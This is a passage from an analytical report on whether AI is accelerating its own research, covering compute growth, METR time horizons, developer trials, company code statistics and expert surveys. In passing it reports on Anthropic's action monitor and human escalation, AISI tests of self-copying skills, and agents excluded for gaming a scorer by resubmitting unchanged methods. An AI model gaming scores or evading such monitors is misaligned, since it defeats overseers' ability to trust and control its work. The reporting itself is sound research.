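The first two methods together give a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The third method uses the same estimate of the brain's computing power as Erdil and Besiroglu's model and Binder's model. If 7 million is closer to the truth than the third method's result, both models overstated the cost of AI labour, at least for tasks that AI can already do.

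01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an article on a personal blog, gives a similar number, 6.8 million, but for the whole world. Its "digital employee" writes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, more than ten times as many tokens as the first row of the table allows, so the two estimates would differ greatly if they counted workers by the same token output.

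Forecasters who estimate the number of AI copies also have to guess how fast each one will run. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projects that a leading company will run a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. If extra speed were as useful as extra copies, that would equal 50 million copies thinking at human speed.

### How fast chips and power are growing

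Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months.

Leading companies have grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares them by converting all their chips into an equivalent number of H100s, an older Nvidia chip.

| OpenAI at the end of | Power use (gigawatts) | Computing power (H100 equivalents) |
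|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million |

Computing power rose about 17-fold in two years, doubling every six months, while power use rose nine- to tenfold. Each watt therefore supported about 1.8 times as much computing as before. In two years, the fastest-growing human populations on record would have grown by less than 9%.

This pace cannot last long. If OpenAI's power use kept tripling every year, the company would need as much energy as the world uses today in a little over eight years. Growth could slow much sooner, because part of it came from leading companies taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests they may hold a much larger share within a few years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. Investment in AI is already close to $1 trillion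 a year, so speeding up chip production would require a dramatic change in the economy.

Demand is also growing faster than supply. The number of tokens AI companies process is rising about tenfold a year, and Epoch AI expects prices for the largest models to rise as a result. Anthropic has already cut its customers' quotas at busy times.

Nobody knows how many more chips and power stations a large AI workforce would need. The missing number, according to *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, is how many tokens each unit of useful work takes. Electricity may hardly limit the number of copies if each unit takes few tokens, but it could become a serious bottleneck if each takes many.

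### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). An agent is an AI copy that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The figure excludes agents on Anthropic's other platforms and all agents run by its customers.

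Anthropic probably had enough chips to run many more than 30,000 agents. Epoch estimates that one Blackwell chip can run about four copies when they process the longest texts, so 30,000 agents would need about 7,000 chips. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s. Claude may need several times as much computing as Kimi K2.6, but running the agents would still take a small part of that total. Their experiments would need additional chips.

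People's time seems to be a tighter limit. Human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The company has automated much of the other supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a monitor that checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August, the monitor examined more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated checks and passes about 50 of them to people.

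Reliability is another reason 30,000 agents are not equivalent to 30,000 employees. In a January 2026 usage report, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each hour of work right, and one mistake spoils the result, it has a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task correctly. Running more copies helps if someone can quickly tell which succeeded, but otherwise each new copy adds to the work of checking.

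Agents are not always cheap. In one Anthropic research project, nine agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is about $22 per agent per hour. In an hour, an agent may do much more than a person on some tasks and fail completely on others, so its output has to be measured task by task.

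## Controlled tests of AI systems doing AI research

Researchers can measure what an AI agent achieves by giving it a task that people have also attempted and scoring both in the same way. Such tests provide evidence about how much faster AI software improves when AI systems become more capable, which METR's researchers identify as the least certain link in the feedback loop.

### METR's time horizon

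METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. It is a measure of difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI system then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

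p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A company that wants to use an agent's work without checking it needs a much higher success rate than that. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 50% and 80% horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026.

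| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon rose 2.4-fold, but the 80% horizon rose only 1.4-fold. If the formula held at the extremes, Opus 4.6 would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

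In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The estimates depend on the tasks used. METR had just enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and on the old collection the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later put the doubling time at roughly four months.

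The collection contains only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of these and estimated the times for the rest. The newest systems fail so few tasks that it is hard to find the length at which their success rate drops to half, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an estimate of "at least" 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

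The doubling time is more robust than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, which changed doubling times by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An earlier rough correction by METR (2026) for errors in the human times lowered the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

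Multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not represent the same amount of progress each time either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. The tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up since 2024.

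These doubling times have shrunk, as they would under strong feedback. Bigger budgets for chips and training could also have shortened them, and the trend alone isn't enough to tell the causes apart.

The trend also describes only self-contained software tasks that a computer can score. According to METR (2026), horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A long horizon in software is therefore little evidence that AI systems could soon run a robot factory.

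Tests of self-copying also measure its component skills separately. The UK AI Security Institute reported that success rates on those skills in controlled settings rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

### Trials with working programmers

METR has also measured whether AI tools save programmers time in their ordinary work. Between February and June 2025, it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

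That result describes tools from early 2025, and AI systems have changed too much since then for it to be evidence about current ones. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies consists of employees' estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). With AI, the ten developers who returned from the earlier trial took 18% less time and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

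METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some therefore refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back certain tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer did none of the tasks assigned that way. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long any one task took.

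The true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), cites an overall speed-up of about 6% and reaches 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI. Even 20% is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers later estimated for themselves, though they used a much stronger model.

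This kind of trial works less well as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will give it up for half their tasks. METR has since examined company records instead. In November 2026 it found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

### Anthropic's training-code task

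Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

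Faster training code lets a company train more with the same chips, so skill at speeding up that code is directly relevant to feedback. But the factor of 52 is not an estimate of the speed-up in real-world training, as Anthropic warns. It depends on how inefficient the starting program was, and companies have already worked hard on the code that trains their largest models, so that code has less room for improvement.

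Every model also starts with the same slow program, so the gains in this test don't accumulate. In a feedback loop, each model would have to improve code that the previous one had already improved. The human figure covers one working day at most, and Anthropic doesn't report how far a person would get in a month. The test does show that within a year AI systems became much better at a well-defined kind of optimisation that AI research needs.

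### Research questions from unpublished papers

Much research has no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data of an unexpected kind. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

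The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers. A few have been accepted, but acceptance depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those accepted.

The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to rented chips and the web. They read the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and his co-authors had surveyed 11 colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People stepped in only to work around a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for more readable writing.

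The reviewers, who had written the original papers, rejected both results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' early ideas had resembled the reviewers' own, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few ways to detect unusual data, failed, and argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

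The agents also had access to an AI reviewer, which never accepted their drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A different system, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated the work on the tabular data. It found a more realistic dataset but used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas. It also failed to make an original contribution.

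Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written the results, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and his co-authors disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the scores were low enough, and the faults obvious enough, that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections.

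It is less clear how much this failure would limit feedback. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, and comes from scaling something up, fixing what breaks and trying again. If so, agents that can do the engineering could speed up progress a great deal while people choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI companies may not need much open-ended research of the kind the study tested. If companies do need it, human judgement becomes one of Jones's weak links.

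### Agents that repair other models

Agents do much better when researchers supply the score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents had to correct ten faults in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's false belief or stating a known falsehood under pressure.

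Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each of ten faults in a small model for up to 48 hours. An agent would read what the others had tried, propose a training method and train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the method by the share of the gap it had closed between the model's original score and a perfect one. For every fault, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

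For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working that long cost around $130, plus the cost of chips. At the study's rate of $150 an hour, one human idea could cost $1,200.

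The comparison favored the agents. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' score is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly, the best would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, on a scale people can't match. They do not treat it as a direct comparison between agents and researchers.

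Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas brought no improvement. However, people had chosen the faults and the tests, which is a large part of directing the research. They excluded 2.4% of 1,601 records of the agents' work for cheating, including some in which an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

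In an earlier Anthropic project, AI agents spent a combined 800 hours studying whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But the method did not transfer cleanly to the larger models in Anthropic's products.

Chen and colleagues came closest to a real feedback loop when they had Claude Sonnet 5 agents train an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model scored nearly as well on the ten faults as the version Anthropic released. This doesn't show that the next system would do research faster, because the training was meant to correct behaviour while largely preserving existing abilities.

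### Judgement and expensive experiments

Choosing what to investigate is much harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

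Anthropic had picked moments when researchers chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% still suggests progress in avoiding detours, but choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing what to study for a year.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents newer METR tests that include larger decisions. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though their results on more easily checked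 tasks continued to improve exponentially.

Finished research is also hard to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI-produced alignment research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A test with a fixed score avoids this problem, but real research often has no such score. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues rejected the bad papers, which is encouraging, but they had no good papers to judge and might have rejected those too.

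Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that scoring by computer also favours tidy tasks. He argues that the tasks AI systems can complete in real research at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

Finally, the tests that agents do best on use short experiments that need little computing power. If each attempt takes half an hour of training on one chip, 150 attempts take 75 hours of chip time. If a useful experiment instead needed 10,000 chips for a month, 150 attempts would take all the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025 for more than five weeks. If the agents ran five at a time, as in the alignment study, they would need two and a half years.

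## Records of AI's part in real research and software work

Controlled tests isolate one task at a time. In a working laboratory, people also have to choose the task, review the result and wait for chips, so a large gain on one task may speed up the work as a whole only a little. Company records cover all of this work, but most of the records about AI research come from the companies that sell the AI systems, and outsiders can rarely check them.

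### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

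Google has published similar figures for longer. In October 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. That was far above Anthropic's figure at the time, probably because the companies counted different things. Google's engineers already used tools that finish a line of code as they type it.

Estimates from public code are lower. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a program trained to recognise AI-written functions in the programming language Python. Across more than 30 million code changes by 160,000 developers, it attributed 29% of functions by American developers to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports traces of AI tools in 17% of the changes that developers proposed to open-source AI projects. That is a minimum, because people can use AI without leaving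 a trace.

None of these shares is a measure of speed. The 29% of Python functions went with a rise of only 3.6% in code contributions. Anthropic explains this kind of gap with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)

Here p is the share of working time that a task used to take, and k is how many times as fast the task has become. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the day writing code and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The whole job becomes 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6, times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the job would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

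### Anthropic's index of who leads the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The levels that matter most at present are AL3 and AL4. Mint explains that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision.

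Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at these two levels, and none was at AL5, where Claude would also have to identify the problem and put its solution into use without help.

Anthropic drew the figures from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own Claude models to rate the work. Nearly all of it falls into two neighbouring levels, so slightly generous ratings could move a lot of work across the line between close direction and supervision. This makes the exact figure of 26% unreliable, but a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is too large to dismiss as rating error unless the work records themselves changed.

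The index also doesn't show how long the work would have taken without Claude. Another Anthropic study, from October, gives a better idea of what slows people down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees. But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, give an instruction or approve something. If the sixfold figure includes the waiting, they were active for only about 1.2 hours for each hour an employee worked. Setting up, directing and supervising AI also grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

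The same study covers hiring, which is useful evidence because the company spends money on it. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Yet the company tripled in size in a year and hired more technical staff in total. Claude seems to do some of the work that beginners did and to make experienced people more worth hiring.

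### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI measured success by having an AI agent classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers gave to other agents. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. This is consistent with the claim, since an intern works under direction. But OpenAI gives no intervention rate for tasks that take a few days, which are several times longer. The success rates also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which may have gone worse than the rest.

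Heavy use of agents by OpenAI's researchers is the best evidence that they find them useful. By mid-August the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour, having overtaken people only in June. Messages to one of the main internal help channels for researchers fell, and one team stopped holding help sessions.

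Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Agents may have caused some of this rise, but the company's computing power had grown a great deal, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

High-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' output. People set priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. OpenAI warns that such work will take up more of researchers' effort as the rest is automated, so overall progress probably won't keep pace with its usage figures.

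### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed outside study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), follows a business software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It uses the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counts pull requests, which are proposals to add a set of changes to a shared codebase.

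The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept climbing as they gained experience. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. If the total had doubled from 100 pull requests to 200, AI would have written 180 and developers 20. Of the 180, 80 would have replaced work that developers used to do by hand, and 100 would have been extra.

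Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters had already been unusually productive. The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own earlier record, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to adjust for company-wide trends. The strictest adjustment lowered the gain from 2 times to about 1.5. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain, and the extra pull requests were larger than before, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was concentrated in newer parts of the codebase and barely appeared in the old ones.

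He and his co-authors treat the result as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was keen on AI and let its engineers use as much of it as they liked. The result suggests that large gains are possible in ordinary work but take most of a year of practice, so a short trial would miss them.

With more code to review, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo or repair didn't rise, which is reassuring about ordinary bugs, but poor design can take years to cause trouble.

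Open-source AI projects show some of the same strain. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with a trace of AI, but weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap. For "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

### From code to finished products

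The main measure used by He and colleagues ends when a developer submits a change. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through to the release of software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

The table shows developers' output after they had adopted, in turn, autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

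| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The figure for pull requests is close to the doubling that He and colleagues found, which makes both more believable. But while commits rose by 180%, releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and his co-authors attribute the difference to the human work involved in later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.25, an unlimited supply of one input would raise output by only 26% in the simple formula with two equally important inputs.

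They also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

These results probably understate the gain somewhat. Developers with more code may put more into each release. Much business software never appears on GitHub or in an app store. People also have limited time to spend on apps, however many good ones there are.

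This last limit doesn't apply inside an AI company. A more efficient training method is valuable as soon as one company uses it, even without customers. The company still has to decide which methods to try and find the chips to test them, so the gain lost between writing code and making progress could be smaller or larger than in ordinary software. The studies show that early measures, such as lines of code, greatly overstate the final gain.

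### Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI were making research much more productive, models should be improving faster. The main public measure of their improvement is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to compare models even after the newest ones have mastered the older tests.

According to Aigazine, the best score on the index rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. AI help with research can hardly explain this acceleration. When it began, AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, and the company would not release its coding agent for almost another year.

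Since then the slope has stayed about the same. Tech Jack Solutions put it at about 15.5 points a year in May 2026, and Epoch's own estimate in September was 14. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Over roughly the same period, agents went from a minor aid to writing most of the code at some laboratories, without a clear change in the slope.

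The straight line is evidence against a strong feedback loop across the industry, which would have made the slope steeper by now. AI may still be contributing, because if good ideas are becoming harder to find, progress might have slowed without it.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That is well below the fourfold gain in output its researchers had estimated for themselves in March.

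METR's finding in November that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled is the strongest evidence so far of an acceleration. Between August and October, METR had access to staff, training data, computing figures and the results of unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. By that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

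The finding fits the risk report fairly well, since 1.9 is just below two. It is harder to reconcile with the steady public index. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index, which may partly explain the difference. hugobowne explains in the online notes *Epoch AI* that Anthropic added hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. A company that starts from behind can also improve faster than the industry's best score.

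METR doubts parts of the result. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. The earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow. To protect information that could help competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual.

Anthropic's informal Slack polls are weaker evidence. In October, some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already warned that people answer such questions unreliably. A 12-fold gain in personal speed is also hard to reconcile with a doubling of progress unless bottlenecks cancel most of the gain.

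Scores jumped with the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that this was the start of a faster trend. One model is weak evidence, because a company can get a single jump by spending far more on one training run. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a similar warning about another promising result. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

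### Naam and Amodei

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that no intelligence explosion is visible. He interprets OpenAI's record of real research tasks as showing no improvement. OpenAI says success rates in its January-to-July record generally rose at several levels of difficulty. Both accounts can be right if the increases were small.

The chart could provide a sharper test. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, it should have grown about 2.8-fold in those six months. By July, agents should have done as well on tasks of four to eight hours as they had in January on tasks of about one and a half to three hours. A much smaller improvement would support Naam, though not conclusively, because researchers give agents harder tasks as agents improve, and two tasks that take a person equally long can differ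 greatly in difficulty.

A test that Epoch AI ran on its own work supports Naam's suspicion of scores. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

Dario Amodei took the opposite view in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The records above support this if he means that AI helps to improve AI, but they don't show that each improvement brings the next one sooner. A self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to keep rising, and METR's estimate is consistent with a single rise to a faster pace.

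### Data that would settle the question

The most informative figure would be the computing power a company needs to reach a fixed level of capability, measured every few months. This would separate the effect of better research from that of bigger budgets, which matters because Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If software efficiency had been tripling each year, doubling the pace would make it improve ninefold a year. If the rate then stayed at ninefold, the acceleration happened only once, but a rise to 15-fold and then 30-fold would be much better explained by feedback.

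Companies could report the share of their research spending that goes to capital instead of people, one of the measures that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes. A rising share could mean that machines are taking over more of the work, or only that chips have become scarcer and more expensive. To measure how AI affects the speed of the work, researchers would have to compare similar projects that used different amounts of AI help, which is difficult now that few people will work without it.

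Companies already hold most of these data. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". OpenAI has said that governments should require companies to track and publish their progress. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. In METR's study, evaluators saw evidence that they were not free to publish, which shows that access alone isn't enough.

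## Surveys and forecasts

Nobody has yet measured how much AI speeds up its own development well enough to settle how strong the effect will become, so many people rely on expert judgement. Expert forecasts range from AI systems that build their own successors by 2028 to the automation of every job around the end of the century. Some of this range reflects disagreement, but much of it comes from asking about different events.

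### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its questions centre on "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The first survey, run in 2016 and described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), included three questions about the probability of an intelligence explosion. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the 2016 questions, and a third round followed in 2023. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answers below were the same in all three rounds.

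| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically within two years of HLMI | 20% |
| The same within 30 years of HLMI | 80% |
| Chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% |
| Chance that AI is vastly better than people two years after HLMI | 10% |

In the survey, the argument in the third row covered technological progress in general, not only AI. The typical researcher gives the argument about even odds of being right but doubts that a dramatic speed-up would follow within two years. These answers are compatible if the loop takes a decade or so to accelerate, for example because new factories and laboratories take time to build.

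Measuring from HLMI may also lower the two-year figure. Someone who agrees with Shulman that an intelligence explosion would start before HLMI could reasonably say that progress would not speed up much after that point, because most of the speed-up would already have happened.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' estimate of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive moved 13 years earlier, but their views on what would follow didn't change. They may hold a settled opinion, or few of them may have thought much about the question. Only 298 people answered the two-year question in 2023. All three rounds took place before AI wrote much of the code at AI companies, so the answers don't reflect the evidence that now matters most.

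### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers surveyed gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. The gap between the two dates was wider in earlier rounds.

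| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that every occupation could be automated |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the forecast dates for "every task" and "every occupation" differ so much. Respondents may picture a clever program when asked about tasks, but nurses, plumbers and judges when asked about occupations. Neither date is very reliable on its own. The direction of change is better evidence because the wording stayed the same. Both dates moved closer to the present in each round.

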